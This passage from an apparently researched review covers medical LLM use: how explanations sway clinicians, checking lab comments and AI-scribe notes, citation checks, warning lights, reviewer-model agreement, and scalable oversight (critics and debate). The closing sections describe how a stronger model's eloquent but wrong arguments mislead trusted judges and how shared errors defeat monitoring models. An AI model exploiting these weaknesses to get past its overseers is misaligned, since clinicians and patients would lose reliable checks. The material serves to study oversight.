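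No group in the trial saw a wrong answer without reasons, so the trial cannot show how much of the harm came from the reasons and how much from the suggested answer. Correct and incorrect explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount, so their confidence did not indicate whether an explanation was right.

### Text that looks like understanding

Lack and colleagues suggest that step-by-step text might persuade people because phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" sound like someone thinking a problem through, so readers credit the model with understanding. This alone does not make them defer, since people don't defer to everyone who can think. But many readers also believe that computers are more objective or more capable than they are, which makes the apparent reasoning seem worth following. Lack and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an AI explanation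 contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

They also warn that readers may generalise too far from a model's success on one task. A doctor who explains pneumonia well can probably explain heart failure too, but a model may fail on a similar task.

The paper is a theoretical argument, but experiments outside medicine support parts of it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had important information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that its 800 participants tended to trust flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, and that a confident tone made them less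 likely to notice errors.

Making a model's written reasons clearer may not help readers judge its answers. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that people found reader-friendly reasoning steps more useful than ordinary ones but judged the answers no more accurately.

Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. That seems too sweeping for clinicians, who can use a reason as a list of findings to look up. The advice suits patients better, because they often cannot tell whether those findings support the diagnosis.

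### Why the results differ

The reader's knowledge probably explains part of the disagreement. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia (DBMI), Xu says that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while for less experienced readers the explanation may become part of the evidence. This fits the lay people and the students, but it fits the radiologists less well because their use of the advice hardly depended on whether the reasons were sound.

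The tasks also differed in how much harm they could reveal. The accuracy of lay people judging moles could fall a long way, but the primary care physicians' accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall. The physicians' results are therefore weak evidence of how a persuasive argument for a different answer would affect a physician who is usually right.

It probably also matters whether the reasons name findings that readers can see and interpret. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were right 79.9% of the time with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% of the time when it also gave explanations modelled on dermatologists' own. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of 85 doctors and medical students, found that written explanations alone led to over-reliance, but that combining them with heat maps worked best. The map shows where to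 look for the finding named in the text, which may make the claim easier to check. Teng's students were answering exam questions, so they had only the written case and their own limited knowledge to judge the explanation by.

A better experiment would give novices and experts the same cases and the same AI diagnoses, some right and some wrong, and vary only the reasons. Each diagnosis would come with no reasons, generic reasons, or reasons that name findings and their location. Readers should diagnose about 60% or 70% of the cases correctly without help, so that their accuracy has room to rise or fall. The researchers would also have to record which diagnosis each reader chose, because accuracy doesn't change when a reader switches from one wrong diagnosis to another.

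Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose readers accept 30% of wrong diagnoses shown without reasons, and good reasons reduce this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 290 assessments of wrong diagnoses in each group, and more if each reader contributes several. Spitzer and colleagues had about 90 such assessments in the group that saw step-by-step reasons.

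Even then, clinicians would need time to read the reasons. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), researchers did not show primary care physicians the AI's reasoning, largely because it was too long to read before seeing the patient.

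## Checking generated text against laboratory values, records and papers

Clinicians who don't have time to read all of an LLM's reasons can still check parts of its answer. Software can compare some claims with the patient's laboratory results before anyone reads the text, and a clinician can look up others in the record or the cited papers. The remaining claims need medical judgement, and harmful errors are often among them.

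### A comment on a blood count

Suppose a blood count shows that a 38-year-old woman's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, is 98 g/L (reference interval 120 to 150), down from 112 three months ago. Her red cells average 72 femtolitres in volume (80 to 100), and her platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, number 460 billion per litre (150 to 400). An LLM writes that her haemoglobin is low and falling, that heavy periods have probably caused iron deficiency, that the deficiency also explains her high platelet count, and that she needs iron tablets but no further tests.

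| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Haemoglobin is low at 98 g/L | A program compares the number, unit and interval with the laboratory's record |
| It has fallen by 14 g/L in three months | A program subtracts one result from the other and compares the dates |
| The patient has heavy periods | A clinician looks in the chart or asks her |
| She is probably short of iron | A clinician judges the pattern, and a test of her iron stores can confirm it |
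| This explains the high platelet count | A clinician has to know that iron deficiency can raise platelets, and can repeat the count after treatment |
| She needs no further tests | Nothing in the record settles this |

A program can also list every abnormal value that the comment leaves out. Here it would find the small red cells, the best evidence in the blood count for iron deficiency.

A program has to turn sentences into data before it can check them. *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs* (Tavolara, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this at the Mayo Clinic. Flow cytometry counts the different types of white cell, and each patient in the study had 34 results on which a pathologist had written a comment. The researchers trained a small LLM on 13,515 past reports and had it write comments for 500 other patients. A second LLM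 then extracted from each sentence the type of cell, whether the comment called it high, low or normal, how abnormal it was, and whether the comment meant a count or a percentage. The researchers compared these details with the laboratory values.

The values did not support 43 of the LLM's 1,283 statements (3.4%) and 51 of the pathologists' 1,355 (3.8%). Some of these may not be errors, because pathologists sometimes know things about the patient that the laboratory values don't show. Although the LLM matched the average pathologist, two pathologists who had agreed on a common style did better. Their error rate was 1.0%, compared with 3.1% for an LLM trained on their reports.

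The LLM was also less likely to mention rare abnormalities. A program could flag these omissions, but it would raise many needless alarms because pathologists deliberately leave out abnormal values that don't matter.

One pathologist then reviewed 20 of the LLM's drafts and rated 17 perfect. The pathologist also found hallucinations in eight of the 20, though only insignificant ones in seven of those eight. At least five of the "perfect" drafts must therefore have contained a false statement.

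### Errors beyond the numbers

Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, gave three LLMs from mid-2025 the blood counts, symptoms and examination findings of 100 patients in Hangzhou, China, along with the diagnosis the doctor first suspected. Four laboratory physicians judged the answers. The models made few errors in listing abnormal values. The only hallucination in 300 answers came from DeepSeek R1, which misread a reference interval.

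Errors were more common when the task required knowledge from outside the report. GPT-5 hallucinated 12 times when it explained the analyser's warning messages. For example, it advised staff to correct white cell counts by hand, although modern analysers do this automatically. Grok 4 gave generic treatment advice in nine cases. All three models sometimes inferred too much about a disease from a single result. A program that compares text with laboratory values would have caught the misread interval but probably none of these other errors.

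The models' first diagnosis matched the final one in 93 cases for GPT-5, 92 for DeepSeek R1 and 89 for Grok 4. When the researchers removed the doctor's suspicion from the prompt, the numbers fell to 79, 77 and 72. The prompt still included the symptoms and examination findings, so the models had lost only the doctor's opinion, although Ye and colleagues conclude that models need clinical context. When the comment confirms a doctor's suspicion, it is therefore partly repeating what the doctor wrote in the prompt. The figures may be lower still for ordinary patients, because the researchers chose cases with characteristic blood counts.

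An LLM can introduce errors if it has to supply the reference interval from memory. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, repeatedly asked three older ChatGPT models for the normal limits of laboratory tests and analysed 246,842 answers about 47 tests. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) was 26.5% for lower limits and 15.8% for upper limits. If the upper limit for a test averaged 100, a typical answer might be 84 or 116, so the same result could be normal according to one answer and high according to the next.

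Some answers were much further off. In one, the model multiplied the range for the drug cyclosporin by the patient's weight, which turned 50–200 ng/mL into 3,500–14,000 ng/mL. GPT-4o's answers varied far less than GPT-3.5's, and current models probably vary less still. The problem is easy to avoid because the laboratory has its own range and can send it to the model with the result.

Even a supplied reference interval has to suit the patient. The LLM in the Kenyan clinics flagged an oxygen saturation that was normal for Nairobi's altitude, and a checking program with sea-level limits would have flagged it too.

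### Advice that matches the record and is still harmful

The Kenyan study also shows that a factual check can reveal little about the quality of advice. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%) and hallucinations in 50. At least 65 of the potentially harmful responses therefore contained no hallucination. The most common faults were recommending an unsuitable drug and failing to mention an important possible diagnosis. Comparing the text with the patient's record would expose few of these faults.

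Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the clinicians' final notes. When a clinician's own first note contained a risk, the LLM's advice led the clinician to remove or reduce it in only 22% of cases. The researchers infer that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. When the researchers later audited the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's note. A clinician can follow that kind of harmful advice by changing nothing, but has to do extra work to follow helpful advice. The researchers found no patient who had been harmed.

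Hospitals that use LLMs for laboratory comments mostly leave the checking to clinicians. At Stanford, an LLM drafts a plain-language message about a patient's results, and a physician reviews every draft before it goes to the patient (Armitage, 2025, *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results*). For *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025) surveyed 244 clinicians who had tried the tool. Of the 93 who replied, 72% found it useful for laboratory results. But 13 of the 16 written remarks about accuracy were negative, including a complaint that the drafts left out some laboratory values or explained them wrongly. The survey did not measure how many errors the drafts contained or how many the clinicians missed. A program could catch the missing values before the physician opens the draft.

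### Linking a note to the conversation

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and have an LLM write the clinical note. To make the note easier to check, a scribe can link each sentence to the part of the conversation it came from:

1. The software divides the transcript into numbered passages.
2. The LLM writes each sentence of the note together with the numbers of the passages it used. Alternatively, a search program finds the passages closest in meaning once the note is complete.
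3. The clinician clicks on a sentence and sees or hears the passage.

The same method works for a summary of a patient's record, with links to earlier notes and results. It is good for finding claims that the LLM has added. If the summary lists an aspirin allergy, the clinician can click the link and find no such allergy in the source. The links can also be wrong, since the LLM generates their numbers in the same way as the rest of the text.

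A link can also mislead if the linked passage is too short. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation in which the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two AI scribes recorded that the patient had received the splint. A link to the sentence that mentions the splint would seem to confirm this, and the clinician would discover the error only by reading on.

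Links don't help clinicians find omissions, because a fact missing from the note has no sentence to click on. To find omissions, the clinician would have to go through the whole conversation and decide whether each part belongs in the note. Software could highlight every passage that no sentence links to, but most of these passages would be greetings, repetitions and small talk.

### Errors in AI scribes' notes

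Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, which were recordings, simulations or scripts with no real patients. The scribes wrote 565 notes. An LLM searched the notes for errors and proposed 5,898 that seemed important. Two different LLMs then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. After this check, 618 errors remained, many of them duplicates, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

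Some of the errors were serious. Two of the scribes documented physical examinations that could not have taken place because the consultation was by telephone. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, for a patient who had mentioned ibuprofen.

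The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a hospital's system would normally supply. Excluding those errors lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues did not compare the scribes with clinicians writing their own notes, so the census cannot show whether scribes make records better or worse.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as an error. For 115 of the notes, Fox and colleagues told one of the LLMs to accept any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, instead of giving it the stricter instruction to refute whatever it could. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two physicians who reviewed samples agreed with 32 of the 33 errors accepted under the stricter instruction, but they also thought that all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were real. Clinicians would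 therefore probably find errors in far more than a third of the notes.

The strict standard accepted 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions, because deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes more judgment than checking whether the transcript supports a statement. As a result, omissions made up 23% of the errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers.

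In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences written by LLMs and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The notes wrongly left out something from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Fox and colleagues point out that a company selling such tools was involved in the study. The 1.47% is a rate per sentence, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure of one note in three. If a note has 20 sentences and errors fall at random, the chance of at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.9853^20, or about 26%.

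### Programs that check notes

Programs that check whether the patient's record supports a note's statements already agree with clinicians most of the time. Fox and colleagues cite a test on hospital-stay summaries in which an LLM with access to the record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. But a program can have a high agreement rate and still miss every error. If only 5% of statements were wrong, a program that approved everything would agree with clinicians 95% of the time. A hospital needs to know what share of the wrong statements the program catches and how many correct ones it flags.

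In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took notes that matched their transcripts and made altered copies, each with one fact removed, added or changed. LLMs then scored the notes for accuracy against the transcripts. When a fact was added or changed, the LLMs scored the altered copy lower than the original 79% to 94% of the time, depending on how the researchers set them up. When a fact was removed, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, since physicians in another study noticed omissions about as often as other errors.

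The researchers' explanation is that "Is anything missing?" gives the LLM no text to examine. They got better results when the LLM first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each of them in the note. They tried this in two forms:

| | Separate steps for listing and checking | One prompt for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
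| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the clinician receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, or 154 in every 1,000. At the rates above, the single prompt would flag about 57 of those 154 notes and about 52 complete ones, so roughly half of its flags would be right. Of the 891 notes without a flag, 97 (11%) would still have an omission. A clinician who didn't look for omissions in unflagged notes would be only slightly safer than one who never looked for them.

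The method with separate steps catches fewer omissions, but its flags may be more useful. A clinician told that the note omits a penicillin allergy can check this in seconds, but one given only a low score has to search the whole note. Both methods miss a fact that is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. They also need new cut-offs for each scribe, because those from the experiment did not work on the commercial scribes' notes.

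### Citations

The first of Ashoo's three checking steps is to confirm that each source exists and contains the claim. When an LLM cites papers, software can do much of this step. The result can help readers judge the answer as a whole.

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 203 orthopaedics exam questions and got 159 right. The researchers checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 of the right ones. They found made-up or misrepresented references in 22 of the wrong answers (50%) and 7 of the right ones (16%), a likelihood ratio of about 3. If these rates hold across all 203 questions, 47% of answers with a bad reference are wrong, compared with 14% of answers with accurate references. A clinician who finds one false citation therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of the answer, but accurate citations are only mild reassurance.

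Many systems now search a collection of documents and give the LLM the relevant passages before it answers, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports that a model with access to a clinical guideline cited it in 89.3% of its answers, often with the chapter and recommendation number. Models without the guideline cited it or another authoritative source in 6% to 25% of theirs. Retrieval made the answers easier to check, but the model that used it still hallucinated in 7.3% of them, more often than some models without retrieval, possibly because it misread passages.

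The second step is to check whether the model's sources support its statements. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an early test in which the sources did not support 30% of the statements made by GPT-4 with retrieval. More recently, *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* found support for about 60% to 65% of the judgements made by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5.

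Ashoo uses this figure to show how much checking medical answers need, but the models were judging whether published studies had a high risk of bias, not advising on patients. A program then searched each study for text that supported the judgement. GPT-5 did only modestly better than GPT-3.5, a far weaker model, which suggests that the search may be part of the problem. If the program failed to find the right passage, a sound judgement would count as unsupported. The study still shows that a model can reach the same judgement as a human reviewer without clear support in the text.

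There is little evidence on the third step, deciding whether the conclusion follows for this patient. Ashoo notes that researchers have hardly tested whether physicians notice a wrong conclusion when every citation behind it is accurate. In the trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI education, those who received error-prone LLM answers were right 76% of the time, compared with 90% in the control group, even though they had access to standard medical references.

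### Whether showing sources reduces over-reliance

Sources could make even readers who don't study them more critical, but they could also make a wrong answer look well researched. The experiments slightly favour sources, though most tested lay people. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and concludes that people rely less on wrong answers when they see sources or noticeable contradictions, whereas explanations alone can make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. In one study, however, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

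It is not clear why sources help. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, although they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The experimenters had chosen sources with correct information, so anyone who opened one could discover the error. When an LLM picks its own sources, they may be irrelevant or contain the same mistake.

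Warren and colleagues asked 208 lay people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims of the kind found on fact-checking websites. Participants could open two documents of evidence with a click on the same screen, then accept the verdict or ask for more research. They rated the documents as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to read the documents.

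If clinicians behave similarly, a system should show the relevant guideline passage beside the claim instead of a link and a persuasive summary. The passage should be long enough to include the conditions on a recommendation, such as which patients it excludes. No experiment has yet tested this design by showing clinicians both right and wrong answers.

### What checking costs

Checking a text completely can take longer than writing it. MedCity News (2024) reported that researchers found 444 errors in 50 GPT-4o summaries of medical records, about nine per summary. According to Clinical Trials Arena, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to mark the errors in one summary. No clinician would check that thoroughly in practice, and a faster check will leave some errors in the text.

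Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, tested a more ordinary kind of review. They randomly assigned 21 eye doctors in Kyoto either to correct drafts by a small LLM or to write the documents themselves from a template. Four withdrew before starting, and the other 17 each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated patients. Specialists who did not know which group had produced each document rated its quality from 0 to 10.

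| | Discharge summary | Referral letter |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write it without the LLM | about 7½ minutes | about 3 minutes |
| Change in time with a draft | 59 seconds less | 53 seconds more |
| Quality without the LLM | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Quality of the corrected draft | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Quality of the uncorrected draft | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Neither difference in time was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful saving or a real delay. The pattern is still plausible, because reading and correcting a draft can easily take longer than writing a short letter. The benefit to quality was clearer. The corrected letters scored significantly higher than those the doctors wrote alone, even though the uncorrected drafts scored lowest of the three. One specialist rated all the documents for each patient, so the scores partly reflect individual taste.

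Other studies also give mixed results on time. The pathologist who tested the flow cytometry drafts finished reports 29% faster on average, but three of the 20 reports took longer. Stanford's clinicians estimated that they saved about a minute per result. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians almost always had to edit AI drafts of replies to patients. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Clinicians' sense that they saved time is therefore poor evidence that they did, and it may also come from checking less.

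Partial checking makes more sense if clinicians know where serious errors tend to be. Fox and colleagues recommend that clinicians who use AI scribes read five things closely before signing: allergies and medicines, examination findings, the patient's name and sex, the diagnosis, and plans that the note records as already carried out. By the census's counts, the matching groups contain 345 of the 618 errors (56%). They also contain 239 of the 295 errors (81%) that the LLMs rated highly important and could assign to a group.

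Suppose that checking a whole note takes five minutes, about as long as writing it, and checking these five things takes one. A clinician who caught every error in the five would find about four-fifths of the serious errors in a fifth of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice because Fox and colleagues chose the five after seeing the errors, so the list will fit other scribes less well, and because clinicians miss many errors even in text they have read. The junior clinicians caught 16% of hallucinations even though they were looking for them.

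Programs can do some of the remaining checking, particularly of numbers, units, dates and missing laboratory values. Clinicians could then spend their minute on claims such as "no further tests needed", which no program can verify by comparing the text with the record. The census cost about $530 in LLM fees for 565 notes, or less than a dollar each.

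## Order of presentation, warnings and review by other models

Hospitals can also change how clinicians receive an AI system's output without changing the output itself. They can have clinicians decide before seeing the advice, show the advice only on request, or add a warning or a second model's assessment. They can also divide the work so that the AI collects the information and a physician approves the decision.

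### Deciding before seeing the advice

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may adjust their own judgement to match it, which is probably part of why wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists reading mammograms. If the clinician decides first, the two opinions stay separate, and agreement between them is evidence that the answer is right.

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, an AI does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. They therefore agree in 62% of cases, and when they agree, the answer is right 56/62, or about 90%, of the time. If the doctor had copied the AI, they would always agree, and the answer would be right 80% of the time. In practice, agreement is weaker evidence than in this example because the same cases are often hard for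 both doctors and AI systems.

In the other 38% of cases, the AI is right about 63% of the time. A doctor who never changes their answer stays at 70% accuracy, and one who always switches gets the AI's 80%. To do better than the AI, the doctor has to find out which answer is right in some of these cases, so they are worth extra time.

Experiments have not shown that deciding before seeing the AI's answer helps much. It made little difference to final accuracy when people judged skin photographs. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares junior specialists who diagnosed first with a workflow in which the AI contributed during their reasoning. Physicians who had already reached the right diagnosis sometimes gave it up for the AI's wrong one. Doctors who decide first may also become attached to a wrong answer because they have written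 it down.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI whose suggestions stay on screen throughout the consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% of those without it. Consultations with the AI took about 11% longer.

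The researchers also ran the AI in the background of the unassisted consultations, so they could count how often doctors made its mistakes without seeing them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of unassisted consultations and 55.8% of assisted ones. The difference could be due to chance. Doctors would probably have made most of the matching errors without the AI, but a reader might have blamed it for all of them if the researchers had not done the background run. The comparison favours the AI in one way, because the unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up. At least one of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes the product.

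Clinicians who decide first may then tell the model what they think. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this, using 61 difficult published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model diagnosed the case alone, then again after reading a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. Its instructions were to do its own analysis.

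When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models' own lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. An expert's list raised the rate by 20.4 points, but that list contained the right diagnosis, so some of the gain may have come from copying.

The simplest remedy is for the model to answer before it sees the clinician's opinion, just as the clinician answers before seeing the model's. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling three recent models that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy they lost when given misleading lists, while keeping the benefit of expert lists.

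### Two trials with planted errors

Clinicians might use advice more critically if it appears only when they ask for it. Ihsan Qazi's group at the Lahore University of Management Sciences has run two trials with advice of this kind, both with physicians trained to use LLMs. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial mentioned earlier, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, standard references, both or neither. Half of the physicians had error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

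| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. Both groups had good advice on three of the cases, so the averages understate the harm from the planted errors. If physicians in the two groups did equally well on those three, the second group's first diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop in accuracy among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

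Making the advice optional therefore did not prevent over-reliance. But no group worked without AI, so we cannot tell whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. The trial also did not compare optional advice with advice that is always on screen.

The second trial tested a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. A control group saw only the advice. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, based on the average of ratings by three LLMs from different companies. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group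 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the general accuracy is 85%, ratings of 100, 100 and 40, which average 80, give a red light. Ratings of 100, 100 and 60, which average 87, give an orange light despite one model's low rating. Displaying the three ratings separately would show this disagreement.

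Every physician in the treatment group saw both the general accuracy figure and the traffic light, so nobody can tell which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because only it distinguished bad advice from good. The general figure might have made physicians more careful, or it might have reassured them too much, because it came from standard tests, while half of the advice in this trial was wrong. To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups: one with neither cue, one with each cue alone, and one with both. They would also need to report scores separately for right and wrong advice, because the cues could help by exposing errors or by encouraging physicians to accept good advice.

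### When the reviewing models share an error

A second model helps only if it detects the first model's mistakes. Suppose an LLM gives wrong advice in 100 cases and each of three reviewing models misses 30 of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only about three cases (0.3³ = 2.7%), but if they miss the same cases, all three will miss 30. A display that based its confidence rating on the reviewers' agreement would then show high confidence in wrong advice in those 30 cases, which could be worse than showing no rating.

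Models from different companies may well share errors, because they learn from much of the same text. The trial was an easy test of review by other models because the researchers had planted the errors, and planted errors are probably easier for other models to spot than ones an LLM makes itself. According to the registered plan, the raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also supplied the advice. It might well flag a mistake that somebody had inserted into its answer, but it would be more likely to accept a mistake of its own.

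The trial also had far more errors than clinicians should meet in practice. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. If half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights correctly flag wrong advice. If 5% of the advice is wrong, only 30% of red lights do, and clinicians may start to ignore them.

Hospitals can also ask the same model several times. Lopez and colleagues gave models a fictional inexperienced clinician's plans, which included some dangerous steps. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that could have killed the patient. When the researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the answers, the share fell to 5.3%. This filters out mistakes that a model makes occasionally, but not those it makes nearly every time.

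### Warnings about the clinician's own decisions

An LLM can also review the clinician's work and show a warning only when it finds a problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a system that did this during real primary care visits. Clinicians made their own entries, and the system colour-coded its assessment of each part of the visit, with red for the most serious concerns. The clinician therefore always decided first, and had nothing extra to read when the system found no problem.

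Over time, clinicians who saw the warnings had fewer visits in which the system's first assessment was red. The researchers conclude that the clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. They found the same trend in warnings about history-taking alone, so it can't be explained entirely by better histories leading to better diagnoses. But clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoided warnings, and the fall in warnings alone doesn't show whether care improved. Warnings also depend on clinicians acting on them. Those who most often left red warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspect that they had generally lost interest.

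Warning clinicians only when the model disagrees with their decision limits over-reliance on suggestions. But if the model makes the same mistake as the clinician, no warning appears, and the clinician may feel that the decision has been checked.

### Judging a system that knows more than its judge

In principle, the physicians in the Lahore trials could have found every planted error. Checking is harder when the AI has more knowledge than the person judging it. Researchers call methods meant to work even then *scalable oversight*. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setting as a powerful model that nobody fully trusts and a weaker but trusted judge who wants to use its work.

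Such a method has to produce better results than simply accepting the model's answers. If the model is right 90% of the time and a judge who spends an hour checking is right 88% of the time, the checking is worthwhile only if it prevents the most harmful errors.

One proposal is to use a *critic*, a model that identifies flaws in another model's answer. Suppose an LLM recommends insulin for a potassium of 6.5. A critic might flag that the haemolysis index is high and that nobody has repeated the test. The physician can confirm both points in the record faster than they could think of them. This makes a critic more useful than a red warning light, which only shows that something may be wrong. But a critic can report flaws that don't exist, and it will miss errors that both models make.

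In another proposal, *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and respond to each other's points, and a person decides which is right. In the potassium case, one copy might argue that the result is false because the red cells burst. The other might reply that the laboratory found no haemolysis. The dispute would then depend on one number that the physician can look up.

Debate works only if it is easier to argue convincingly for a true answer than for a false one. That seems likely when the argument depends on a fact in the record. It is much less certain when the sides disagree about which of two drugs will suit a patient better, because the physician has nothing to look up and may choose the more eloquent side.

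Judges are also prone to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A judge who knows that the model is usually right will tend to believe its answer. In one test of this, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 members of the public difficult questions on which a 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss the questions with the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

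Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Both can be true because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, and when it was right, arguments for the wrong answer may have misled some people. Showing both arguments could still be worthwhile in medicine if it prevents the dangerous errors.

In the other study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and searched the internet to verify them, some with research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Clinicians who look up an LLM's diagnosis could be misled in the same way, because a search for "pneumonia" and the patient's symptoms will find plenty of pages that connect them.

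Earlier experiments had looked more promising because people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from one of them and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that people may have gained mainly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. A specialist can do the same, but this becomes less useful as models get better at answering the questions specialists can answer. Recchia and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a single model argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and so became less accurate.

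None of this work tested clinicians on their own patients. The closest medical evidence is the encouraging but small study in which ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. A proper test would show physicians errors that an LLM made naturally, not planted ones, and compare a critic, a debate and plain advice.

### An AI that takes the history and a physician who approves the advice

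Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an experimental LLM system for medical conversations. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, designed a version that leaves medical advice to a physician:

1. AMIE interviews the patient by text. Another model checks every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or personal advice.
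2. AMIE writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
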